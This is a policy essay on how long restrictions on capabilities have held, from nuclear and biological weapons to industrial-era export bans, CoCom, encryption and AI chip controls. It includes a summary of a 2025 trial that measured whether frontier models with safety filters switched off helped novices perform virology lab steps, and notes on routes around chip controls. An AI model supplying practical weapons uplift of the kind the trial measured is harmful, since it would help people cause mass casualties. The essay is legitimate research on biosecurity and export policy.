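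Several things discouraged countries from building nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend allies that gave up nuclear ambitions, and the Soviet Union suppressed those of its own allies. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and nearly every country has now joined. A government that broke the promise risked sanctions or military attack, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Robichaud thinks the most important influence may have been the spreading belief that respectable countries do not build such weapons.

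In 1963 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, named eight states that might acquire nuclear weapons within ten years. China, Israel, India and South Africa eventually did, though South Africa later dismantled its six warheads. Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany did not. If technical ability had determined which states built a bomb, those four should have been among the first. Australia, Japan and West Germany had American protection, which fits Robichaud's account. Sweden was neutral and had no such guarantee, so alliances cannot be the whole explanation.

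Similarly, civil nuclear power gives a country trained staff and sometimes material, but the political scientist Nicholas Miller found in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that it seldom leads to weapons. He argues that a civil programme also makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect and sanctions more painful, because the reactors depend on foreign supplies.

Weak demand is hard to distinguish from effective controls. A government that expects ten years of expensive work followed by sanctions may never start, and historians will then count it among the states that did not want a bomb. But Sweden and Japan show that the small number of nuclear states is poor evidence for how long a restriction can last. Many states became able to build a bomb, or came close, decades ago, and their governments chose not to go further. Some of the reasons for that restraint do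 not apply to criminal groups, which have signed no treaties and have no allies to lose.

### What a bomb programme has to learn by doing

MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that the skill required was a serious obstacle for the states that did want a bomb. Their first example is Los Alamos, where even the people in charge expected the design to be easy once the material was available. In 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, thought that half a dozen physicists could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for eighteen scientists, twenty assistants and five secretaries. The laboratory outgrew that plan because the hard part turned out to be practical engineering, much of it outside nuclear physics.

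MacKenzie and Spinardi's second body of evidence comes from interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of American weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s these laboratories had design programs of up to a million lines of code and some of the fastest computers in the world. The designers still said the programs were only approximations and that knowing when to trust them took experienced judgement. One designer had tried to put this judgement into a classified textbook and failed. A new designer needed about five years to become useful, and by one estimate the United States had perhaps fifty good designers at the time. Some of the interviewees were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to stress how much they learned from testing, but MacKenzie and Spinardi found that the minority who favoured a ban also thought such skill mattered.

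They also compared how long each country took to get its first bomb:

| State | Programme began | First test or weapon | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 |

Every later programme took longer than the first, although its scientists knew from the start that a bomb was possible. If written knowledge were enough, later programmes should have been faster. However, these times also include the years spent producing fissile material, and they depend on how much each government was willing to spend. The British case fits the argument badly, because more than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, yet Britain took longer than the Soviet Union, which had only documents.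 Britain was slower partly because other British organisations would not release skilled staff.

The early record of the laboratory at Livermore is closer to a test of skill alone, because the laboratory had access to the American stock of fissile material. It opened in 1952 with full access to Los Alamos's written records but few people who had designed a weapon. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed so badly that one left the tower under the bomb standing, and it had no success until 1955. Inexperience may not explain these failures, though, because Livermore was deliberately trying something new, and the first Soviet, British, French, Chinese and Indian tests all seem to have worked.

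If making a bomb depends on practised skill, people can lose the ability to make one. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that after a break of about two generations in design and production, nobody would be left who had done the work. Building a weapon again would be closer to inventing it than to copying it, even with complete records. They do not expect this to make disarmament permanent, because people would still know that a bomb is possible, and the nuclear power industry and work on conventional explosives would keep related skills alive. But rebuilding would take longer, which would give other countries more time to notice. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) also treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of making disarmament hard to reverse.

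A state can now buy much of what Los Alamos had to invent, but Iraq tried this from the mid-1970s and still had no bomb by the 1991 Gulf War. It had plenty of money, a thorough collection of published research, and Western suppliers for furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras. Yet none of its several designs was final, and it had not produced enough material for one bomb. Inspectors blamed a lack of skilled people, but skill was only part of the problem, because Israel's bombing of the Iraqi reactor in 1981 had forced the programme to turn to enriching uranium, which was harder. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, by Dennis, says a nuclear programme also needs institutions able to manage a large construction project, and these are as hard to import as skilled people.

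None of this rules out a crude bomb made from stolen material. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that a very small group might be able to build one. Edward Teller called the idea a myth, and Taylor later signed a more cautious assessment that put more weight on the skills required. Nobody is known to have tried. Experts disagree about how much the need for skill would hinder terrorists, so guarding the material is the safer defense.

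### Biological weapons without a choke point

Biological weapons have no equivalent of fissile material. The organisms occur in nature and multiply, and most of the equipment is also used in medicine and industry. Demand is weak among states, and nearly all have joined the 1972 convention that bans these weapons. But some governments and groups have wanted them badly, and their efforts show how much a lack of skill alone can hold a programme back.

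Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists for *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which describes the Soviet Union's difficulties in moving production of an anthrax weapon to a new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The plant had the written procedures from an existing military site, a large budget and experienced staff brought in from elsewhere. The work still took about four years, until about 1987, though the Soviet Union did eventually produce the weapon, as determined states usually do.

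Less capable programmes achieved much less for their effort. Iraq produced biological agents before the 1991 war but only crude weapons to deliver them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had far more money than most terrorist groups and several members with scientific training. It tried repeatedly in the early 1990s to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin, but nobody is known to have died as a result. The cult then turned to a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin, and killed thirteen people on the Tokyo underground in 1995.

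Ouagrham-Gormley attributes these failures to organisation as much as to individual ability. Useful skill belongs to teams whose members work together for years and talk freely about what went wrong. A secret programme separates its staff, discourages questions and often chooses people for loyalty. If this is right, secrecy helps a programme avoid discovery but makes it worse at building weapons, and pressure that makes it more secretive can slow it down even when inspectors find nothing.

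In 2002 scientists at Stony Brook, in New York State, announced that they had made poliovirus from its published genetic sequence. Kathleen Vogel interviewed them for *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) and found that their success depended on many years of work with that virus, although many commentators had concluded that almost anyone could now do the same. One step had been published long before, but it worked reliably only for people who had learned it hands-on in a laboratory.

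These are only a few cases, and a successful secret programme might never be discovered. Techniques also get easier. Commercial suppliers now routinely do some of what the Stony Brook laboratory had to do by hand, so skills whose rarity protected the public in 2002 may no longer be rare. Nor does the need for skill stop people who already have it. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 were sent by an experienced researcher at an army laboratory, who died before any trial.

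### Whether AI supplies the missing skill

AI models now outscore experts on several written tests of laboratory knowledge. If a chatbot can also coach a beginner through the practical work, it lowers the main barrier to biological weapons for the people that barrier has stopped so far. In most studies of this, participants wrote plans or looked things up, and the few studies that put beginners in a real laboratory were short or had at most ten participants.

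Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a much larger study. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other half had only the internet. Everyone worked on five tasks that represent stages in making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy research. Participants received goals but no instructions, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

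The main measure was how many people finished the three central tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) did so, which is no real difference. The clearest sign that AI helped was in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with it and 55 per cent without. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also got further through almost every stage of the work, even where few people finished. Across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

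Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the idea that people learn practical skills by watching someone do the work. The models also made mistakes in detailed design tasks, and a beginner may not recognise a wrong answer. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is good evidence that the models of that summer did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but weak evidence that they gave no help. A real attempt would also require obtaining materials, setting up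 a laboratory and joining the stages into one project, none of which the trial included.

Specialists had expected growing cells to be difficult to learn without a teacher, yet more than half of the group without AI learned to do it in eight weeks. Some skills may seem hard only because people usually learn them from a colleague, so tacit knowledge may be a weaker barrier than it appears.

The results are weaker evidence about people with some training. Hong and colleagues suggest that an expert can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions, which would explain why AI seems to help working scientists more than it helped these beginners. If so, the barrier would fall for a biology graduate or a small state programme before it fell for the lone novice, who is the focus of most public discussion.

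The results are also dated, because OpenAI released GPT-5 six weeks into the trial and developers have released much stronger models since. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst case. A developer deciding whether a new model has crossed a biological capability threshold would need a fresh trial, and this one took eight weeks in the laboratory and another six months to publish.

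## How long export controls worked and what ended them

Nuclear exporters control a short list of goods that have few ordinary buyers. Governments have also tried to control exports of goods that many ordinary buyers want. Britain did this with textile machines during the industrial revolution, and the Western allies did it with computers that the Soviet bloc wanted to buy. The United States tried to control encryption software and is now trying to control advanced chips.

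An export control can stay in law long after it has stopped keeping goods from foreign buyers. Britain restricted exports of textile machinery for 147 years, and the embargo on the Soviet bloc lasted 45 years, but foreign buyers obtained controlled machines under both. Legal dates are therefore a poor guide to how long a control worked, and the extra price buyers had to pay can be a better one.

### British machines and the people who could build them

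Parliament first banned the export of stocking frames, a kind of knitting machine, in 1696. In 1718 it outlawed recruiting skilled workers for foreign employers, and from 1774 it extended the export ban to cotton and linen machinery. Later acts added equipment for working metal, glass, leather and clay.

Samuel Slater, the best-known evader, took knowledge abroad rather than a machine. He had risen from apprentice to overseer in an English mill that used Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning machines. According to the National Park Service's *Early American Manufacturing*, Slater memorised the details, passed as a farmer and sailed to America, attracted by bounties for textile technology. In December 1790 he started the first permanent American cotton-spinning mill, at Pawtucket in Rhode Island, about nineteen years after Arkwright opened his first water-powered mill in 1771. A German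 merchant, Johann Gottfried Brügelmann, had a similar mill running near Düsseldorf by 1784.

The law does not explain all nineteen years. Americans spent eight of them at war with Britain, and David Jeremy's *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* found that market forces and technical limits also helped determine what entrepreneurs around Philadelphia adopted, and when. But earlier American mills had failed, and the skill spread quickly once Slater arrived, because he knew how to run the machines. He trained a generation of millwrights, and by about 1810 the country had 61 cotton mills.

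Parliament lifted the ban on emigration in 1824, after a committee condemned it as bad policy. It kept the ban on machinery but let the Board of Trade license exceptions. Officials chose these badly, letting out heavy machines and holding back light, ingenious ones. In an 1841 debate recorded in Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery*, the MP James Emerson Tennent said he had heard that in practice officials passed anything driven by a screw an inch and a half thick. They also allowed free export of machine tools, the machines that make other machines. Tennent compared this to giving foreigners the tree and refusing them the fruit. In the Defense Science Board's later terms, Britain was controlling the product while releasing the keystone equipment needed to make it.

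Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, found from the Board of Trade's records that the policy grew steadily more contradictory and harder to enforce. The blog post *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, which summarises the article, attributes this partly to a change in the technology. Much of what had existed only in the skill of craftsmen was now in drawings and machine tools, and British policy did not keep up.

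Smuggling became an ordinary trade, with insurance against discovery. Machine-makers told Parliament that it cost 10 to 25 per cent of the value of a small machine, 40 to 50 per cent for a bulky one, and about 25 per cent for everything in a cotton mill. One exporter shipped 500 cutters for finishing woollen cloth as chaff cutters, and boasted about it.

These premiums come closest to measuring the ban's effect. By 1843 the effect was small, according to figures from the minister proposing repeal, recorded in Hansard's *House Of Commons*. Machines made abroad cost 20 to 30 per cent more than British ones. Transport and import duty would use up most of that difference, so buying British machines legally would save a foreign manufacturer only 5 to 10 per cent on machinery. Machinery made up at most 5 per cent of the value of the finished goods, so the ban added only a quarter to half of one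 per cent to a foreign competitor's costs.

The minister and the machine-makers both wanted repeal, so they had reason to make the ban look useless. Tennent, who was undecided, agreed that the law had failed to keep machines in the country, but he gave an example of how it still made them expensive abroad. A new linen mill at Ghent had cost about £8 a spindle, when better machinery would have cost £5 or less in Belfast.

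By then British machine-makers were losing orders to competitors that had hardly existed in 1825. Belgium exported £69,000 worth of machinery in 1834 and averaged £146,000 a year over the five years before the 1843 debate. The cotton and woollen manufacturers, whom the ban was supposed to protect, had stopped objecting to export licences. Parliament repealed what was left of the ban in 1843.

### CoCom

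In November 1949 the United States and its European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep the Soviet bloc from getting military technology and *dual-use* technology, which has both civilian and military applications. Japan joined later, and membership eventually reached seventeen countries. CoCom was not based on a treaty. Its members met in Paris and agreed unanimously on lists of controlled goods, which each government was responsible for enforcing.

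Soviet buyers used spies, front companies, false labels and routes through third countries to get around the controls. In the most notorious sale, however, a Soviet trading organisation linked to the KGB bought four computer-controlled milling machines directly from the Japanese company Toshiba Machine, for $17.4 million in April 1981. The machines stood two storeys high and could shape propellers 30 feet across, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case*. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computer controls. Toshiba told the Japanese trade ministry that the machines were a simpler model that CoCom permitted, intended for a civilian plant.

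The suppliers also gave the Soviets some of the know-how. They were still adjusting the software on site between 1982 and 1984, according to Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*. The machines let Soviet shipyards make smoother propellers, which made submarines quieter and harder for NATO to follow. In the CIA's *The Toshiba Case*, a CIA officer recalls that Norway admitted the breach in early 1987 and Japan by July, about six years after the sale.

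Congress reacted to the sale with sanctions and talk of $30 billion in damage. Darrow Godeski Merton, in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* (2025), calls the basis of that figure hyperbolic because it assumed the United States would have to replace its entire nuclear submarine fleet. Nobody has established how much damage the sale actually did.

The allies also quarrelled over how much to control. During the Korean War they applied stricter rules to China than to the Soviet Union, but Britain dropped the stricter rules in 1957 and the separate arrangement for China soon ended. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from using American technology to build a Soviet gas pipeline. Several European governments told their companies to honour the contracts, and the administration gave way within months. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard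 Then, Harder Now*, see a pattern in such disputes: control lists tend to grow, longer lists are harder to enforce, and weak enforcement in one country gives companies elsewhere a reason to sell.

Some evidence suggests that the embargo slowed the Soviet Union anyway. Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet purchases of Western technology, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on military development. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export-control work, estimated in 1978 that controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. Mountain had an interest in the policy's success, and his estimate covers the whole lead, so the part due to controls was presumably smaller. Merton thinks the strongest indirect evidence is how hard Soviet officials lobbied against the embargo.

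Most American analysts put more weight on the failings of Soviet industry. In 1986 the CIA estimated that Soviet semiconductor production was eight to nine years behind, and it called export controls only "possibly" a cause. The Soviet Union bought 4,000 Xerox photocopiers, yet a 1975 survey found many of them unused and 85 per cent of design offices still copying drawings by hand. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee competing for the same IBM computer. Copying foreign chips may also have kept Soviet engineers behind, because each design was out of date by the time they had reproduced it.

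Nobody had the data to settle how much difference CoCom made. A National Academies panel complained in 1987 that reliable figures were scarce, and according to a later Hoover Institution paper, even studies that looked for an effect found no substantial evidence of a large one. CoCom most plausibly added a few years at most to the delay for particular items, on top of a gap that would have existed without it. The economy it targeted could not use the copiers it bought, so it lost little when it was refused others. A more efficient rival would replace a forbidden item sooner, but would lose more while it waited.

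CoCom's members dissolved it in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 participating countries, including Russia. It is not aimed at any particular country and leaves far more to each government's discretion. CoCom's 45-year life therefore reflects how long the allies had a common enemy.

### Encryption

The United States had long licensed exports of encryption as if it were a weapon. Few people objected while governments were almost the only customers. By 1990, public-key cryptography, which GCHQ had tried to keep secret, had been in print for more than a decade, and a single programmer could turn it into a product.

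In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let anyone with a personal computer encrypt messages in a way no government was known to be able to break. Somebody posted it on the internet, and within days people abroad had copies. Volunteers in Europe and New Zealand helped write the next version, which came out in September 1992. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

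In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, which anyone could export freely, although the law restricted exports of the same program in electronic form. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of printed pages of a newer version and rebuilt the working program from them.

Companies could not behave like this, so the controls did restrict them. From 1992 they could get quick approval to export software whose keys were no longer than 40 bits. An attacker who tries every key has to test up to 2^40 of them, or about a trillion, and each extra bit doubles the work. Netscape therefore sold Americans a web browser with 128-bit keys and gave most foreigners a 40-bit version, which was easier to break by a factor of 2^88. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found one of Netscape's 40-bit keys in eight days, using computers that were otherwise idle. In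 January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke another 40-bit cipher in three and a half hours.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 to challenge the export controls because he wanted to publish an encryption program without asking for a licence. A federal judge ruled that source code was speech protected by the Constitution, and in May 1999 an appeals panel agreed by two votes to one. The appeals court then decided to rehear the case before more judges, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing took place.

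By that time the controls were costing American companies sales while doing little to keep encryption from foreigners. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. More than half the members of the House of Representatives had cosponsored a bill to relax the rules. In January 2000 the Clinton administration let companies export ordinary commercial encryption of any strength to most of the world after a single technical review.

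Within days of PGP's release, the controls no longer kept strong encryption from foreign governments or criminals who wanted it. They continued to limit people who used whatever encryption came with their browser until 2000. This may have helped American intelligence agencies a good deal, since they could read more foreign traffic while weak encryption was the default, but no public evidence shows how much.

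Software still supported the weak encryption after the law that required it had ended. In 2015, researchers found that many web servers still accepted the short export keys, and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them. The people this endangered included Americans, whom the original controls had never covered.

### Chips, machines and rented computing

Advanced chips can't be shared over the internet, and making them takes a factory full of specialised machines. A few companies in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States build the most advanced of these machines. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making them. Japan and the Netherlands tightened their own controls on chipmaking machines in 2023.

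American officials have revised the rules nearly every year since, usually because buyers had found a way round them. In late 2023 they added more types of machine and extended the licence requirement to 21 more countries, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains. They also began to require a licence to send chips to Chinese companies' offices in other countries. They had to restate that rule in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

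The US has both tightened and loosened its controls on chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced a worldwide licensing system for chips, which the Trump administration declined to enforce. A year later BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, stopped presuming that it would refuse applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, and began to consider each one separately, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Applicants had to give BIS a list of any remote users in China.

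Remote use was the largest remaining gap. A developer in Beijing can train a model on a chip that stays in Malaysia, because only data has to cross the border. A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, which BIS (2026) said was meant to stop companies from getting around the controls by renting computing power in third countries.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule, which requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. The rule applies above 12 million units of *total processing performance*, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760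 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a large order between buildings. Those already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Officials suspect that chips are being diverted through Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, so the rule also requires licences for chips going to those countries, with an exception for American companies.

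For comparison, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, nearly three times the new limit. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rules, and the US government banned its sale to China in 2023.

People who think the controls have failed often cite DeepSeek's success. Lind and Mastanduno argue that China is obtaining forbidden technology and, unlike the Soviet Union, using it well. Huawei, the Chinese electronics company that American sanctions were supposed to cripple, diversified, developed its own operating system and grew again. Galeev and Sastry add that TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, may have made millions of AI chips for Huawei despite the controls. Chinese companies have also recruited engineers from TSMC and from ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, and so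 gained tacit knowledge that Soviet industry could rarely get.

Others think the controls are working as well as anyone should expect. Chinese chip factories have had equipment shortages and low yields of usable chips. The historian Chris Miller says that even the best controls can only "throw sand in the gears". Chinese developers' efforts to rent and smuggle American chips suggest that domestic chips are not good enough or too scarce. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who said the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to Nvidia chips overseas.

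Moonshot's forecast is one of the few estimates of delay in months, and it is for a complete loss of access, which may never happen. The gap between the best Chinese and American models is a poor measure of the delay caused by controls, because some of it would exist without them and Chinese developers can narrow it by learning from published research and from American models.

A rough calculation shows what size of delay to expect. Suppose that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, and that controls multiply a developer's costs by *k*. A developer with a fixed budget then reaches that level late by

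*delay in years* = ln *k* / ln *g*

The cost of training the image classifier that Pilz and colleagues described fell 200-fold in four years, which makes *g* about 3.8. At that rate, even a large cost increase would only briefly delay a developer from reaching a given level of ability. Controls that doubled its costs would delay it by about six months, and controls that raised them tenfold would delay it by about twenty-one. The classifier is an old and simple system, so the rate for today's models may be quite different. A developer that cannot get enough chips at any price could also wait much longer.

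### Why some controls held better than others

| Regime | In force | Main ways round it | Effect on buyers | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British ban on recruiting artisans | 1718–1824 | Emigrants in disguise | Part of a 19-year wait for American mills | Parliament judged it bad policy |
| British ban on exporting machinery | 1696–1843 | Smuggling, drawings, legal machine tools | Smuggling premiums of 10 to 50 per cent | Evasion, and lost sales for machine-makers |
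| CoCom | 1949–1994 | Spies, false labels, third countries | Probably a few years at most, for some items | The Soviet Union collapsed |
| American encryption controls | Cold War–2000 | Internet, books, foreign products | Days for PGP, years for ordinary browsers | Foreign products, industry and the courts |
| Chip controls | Since 2022 | Smuggling, foreign offices, rented computing | Scarcity and higher costs, with no agreed delay | Still in force |

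How long a control lasted depended most on whether the item could be copied. PGP was abroad in days, while a Soviet agency needed a willing manufacturer and a false declaration to get four milling machines. Controls on a physical item are still weak if its design or the results it produces can travel separately. Slater carried the design of Britain's spinning machines out of the country in his memory, where a search of his ship could not find it. American customs officers can stop a crate of chips, but they can't stop someone from sending abroad the results of a calculation run on those chips.

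When few countries supply a technology, fewer governments have to agree on controlling it. A 1987 draft study, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*, found that strict controls could help only where the United States alone had the technology, and that such cases were becoming rarer. The chip controls come closer to that condition than CoCom did, since three governments cover most of the critical machines. But Lind and Mastanduno point out that the United States has more at stake in the military contest with China, while its allies in Europe and East Asia have more at stake in trade. If one of the three governments stopped cooperating, foreign availability could return quickly.

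Controls also lose support at home when they hurt the industry they restrict. After Congress tightened controls on satellite technology in 1999, European manufacturers gained customers. Merton puts the American share of the commercial satellite market at 73 per cent in 1995 and 25 per cent in 2005, though some of that decline may have had other causes, since the first figure predates the new law by four years. Britain's ban lasted as long as the textile manufacturers it protected were willing to defend it against the machine-makers it harmed. CoCom was easier to defend because its supporters could cite Soviet submarines as a reason for the controls.

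Denying a country a technology can also create a competitor that makes the control pointless. During the Napoleonic Wars, some parts of the French Empire lost more of their trade with Britain than others. Réka Juhász's *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (2018) found that the regions better protected from British competition built more mechanised spinning capacity, and that the advantage lasted. But the war kept out British yarn more than British know-how, so this is stronger evidence about protecting an industry than about denying it machines.

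Zurich is a closer parallel. According to a written statement by British machine-makers, manufacturers there stopped making cotton machinery once Britain began to license its export, because they could not compete. Flax machinery was still banned from export, and Zurich's buyers were ready to order it from France and Belgium if Leeds could not deliver. The machine-makers were arguing in their own interest, but Belgium's envoy also reported that Belgian makers were losing business in the machines that Britain had released for export.

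One argument for the looser policy of January 2026 is that selling China some advanced chips might discourage its chipmakers in the same way. But Zurich's machine-makers depended entirely on customers for their income, while the Chinese government has reason to keep supporting its chipmakers whatever the US allows, because US rules change so often.

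## How to estimate the life of a new restriction

Estimates of how long a new restriction will last can start from how long earlier ones lasted. The table below lists the main cases by duration. It names the actor in each case because duration depends on the actor, so the hydrogen bomb has two entries.

| Capability | Duration | Against whom | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGP encryption software | Days | Anyone abroad with a computer | Copying over the internet |
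| Weights of Meta's Llama model | 7 days | Lone individuals | Leak |
| Methods in the H5N1 papers | 6 months | Scientists outside the review | Repeal |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | 3 years | Soviet Union | Mostly rediscovery |
| TEA laser | About 3 years | British laboratories | Repeal, then help from working laboratories |
| Atomic bomb | 4 years | Soviet Union | Soviet programme, helped by spies |
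| Idea of public-key cryptography | 7 years | Outside researchers | Rediscovery |
| Strong encryption in web browsers | Up to 8 years | Ordinary foreign users | Repeal |
| Gas centrifuge designs | About 15 years | Pakistan | Leak |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 16 years | Outside researchers | Rediscovery |
| Arkwright's spinning machines | 19 years | American mill owners | An emigrant overseer |
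| Principle of the hydrogen bomb | 27 years | Magazine readers | Outsiders working from open sources |
| Advanced AI chips | 4 years so far | Chinese companies | Still in force, with evasion |
| Nuclear weapons | 81 years so far | Criminal groups | Still holding |

CoCom is missing because nobody has established how long it delayed any particular machine.

### What separates the long durations from the short ones

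The most important factor is whether someone can get the capability by copying a file. PGP and Llama were finished software, and both got out within about a week. A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and as far as anyone knows, no criminal group has ever had one.

When outsiders can work out a capability for themselves, the number of able groups trying matters most. It distinguishes the two Soviet bombs, which took three and four years, from differential cryptanalysis, which took outsiders sixteen. Tacit knowledge ranks third. Lack of it delayed the Soviet anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk by about four years, but a state or company with enough money usually acquires it in the end.

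Guarding against leaks matters less than its reputation suggests, since spies probably saved the Soviet atomic programme only a year or two. It matters much more for software, because a thief who takes the file has the whole capability. Political support for a restriction matters least against a determined rival, who has often found a way round it before the law changes. It can be decisive for ordinary buyers. Foreign users of web browsers, for example, got strong encryption when the American government changed its rules.

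Some cases fit this ranking badly. Fissile material was a strong choke point in the 1940s, but the Soviet Union got past it in four years because its government would commit almost any resources to doing so. Biological weapons have no choke point, yet Iraq and Aum Shinrikyo had little success with them. The principle of the hydrogen bomb stayed out of print for decades, although one journalist needed only months to find it.

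A Defense Science Board task force (1970), chaired by Frederick Seitz and including Edward Teller, ranked American military secrets in a similar order. It thought detailed drawings and manufacturing techniques were worth protecting, but research hardly was, because a reasonably sophisticated group can repeat it if it tries. The task force guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, and advised against relying on more than one year for anything vital. It added that secrecy works best against scrupulous friends and incompetent people, who are not serious threats.

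One of its examples was that secrecy had not "long delayed" the British and Chinese hydrogen bombs. Whether the delay was long depends on when you start counting. China tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1967, fifteen years after the United States but less than three years after its own first atomic bomb.

### Missing and unfinished cases

The table's fourteen cases are too few for statistics, and they include only restrictions that somebody wrote about. Secrets that never came out are missing, which makes the typical duration look too short. Historians also write more about spectacular failures than quiet successes. There are many books about the Soviet bomb, but few people have heard of the 11,000 wartime patent applications that Gross (2019) studied, for which secrecy seems to have worked. Controls that failed at once and did no harm also leave little record, which biases the table somewhat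 in the other direction.

The factors also occur together. Nuclear weapons have a choke point, require scarce skills and fall under a treaty, and few governments want them, so nobody can tell from the nuclear record alone how much the choke point contributes.

Commercial products provide a larger sample. *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) measured how long 46 major new products were on sale in the United States before competitors entered the market. The average fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. Competitors consider patents and profits as well as know-how, so these figures don't transfer directly to weapons or AI. But they suggest that an eighteenth-century duration, such as Arkwright's, is a poor guide to the present. Peter Swire, a specialist in privacy law, argues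 similarly in Just Security that governments once kept many intelligence secrets for 25 years or more but now often lose them well before that.

A restriction still in force after four years has a life of at least four years, and the *Kaplan–Meier* method is a standard statistical way to use that information. For each age at which a restriction failed, the method multiplies the estimated chance of surviving to that age by the share of the remaining restrictions that survived past it. A restriction that was repealed or is still in force counts as remaining until the last age at which it was known to hold, and is then left out.

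Five secret ideas, with rounded durations, illustrate the method. Secrecy failed after 3 years for the hydrogen bomb, 4 for the atomic bomb, 7 for public-key cryptography and 16 for differential cryptanalysis. The wartime patents stayed secret for about 5 years, until repeal. After the first failure, four of the five secrets remain, so the chance of surviving is 4/5. After the second, it is 4/5 × 3/4, or 60 per cent. The patents then drop out, leaving two secrets, and the failure at 7 years halves the chance to 30 per cent. The median is therefore 7 years. Counting the repeal as an ordinary failure would have made it 5. Neither number is much use as a forecast, because the cases are few and famous, but the two-year correction is as large as many of the differences people argue about.

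*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) applied the same method to a much better sample. The secrets were *zero-day vulnerabilities*, flaws in software that its makers don't yet know about. A private research group gave RAND, an American research institute, its records from 2002 to 2016 of 207 such flaws, including some that were still secret, and the programs that exploit them. A quarter of the flaws became public within about a year and a half, another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years, and the average life was 6.9 years.

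Ablon warns that the results apply only to similar collections. In these results, a secret is also counted as lost only if the flaw became public. Clary (2017) points out in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* that a hostile intelligence service might find a flaw and stay silent, and that the figures exclude theft, which is how outsiders got some American hacking tools.

### The silk monopoly

China's silk monopoly has no usable start or end date, though people sometimes cite it as the longest successful restriction in history. According to City University of Hong Kong's *On the Road*, China punished by death anyone who gave away the secret of making silk.

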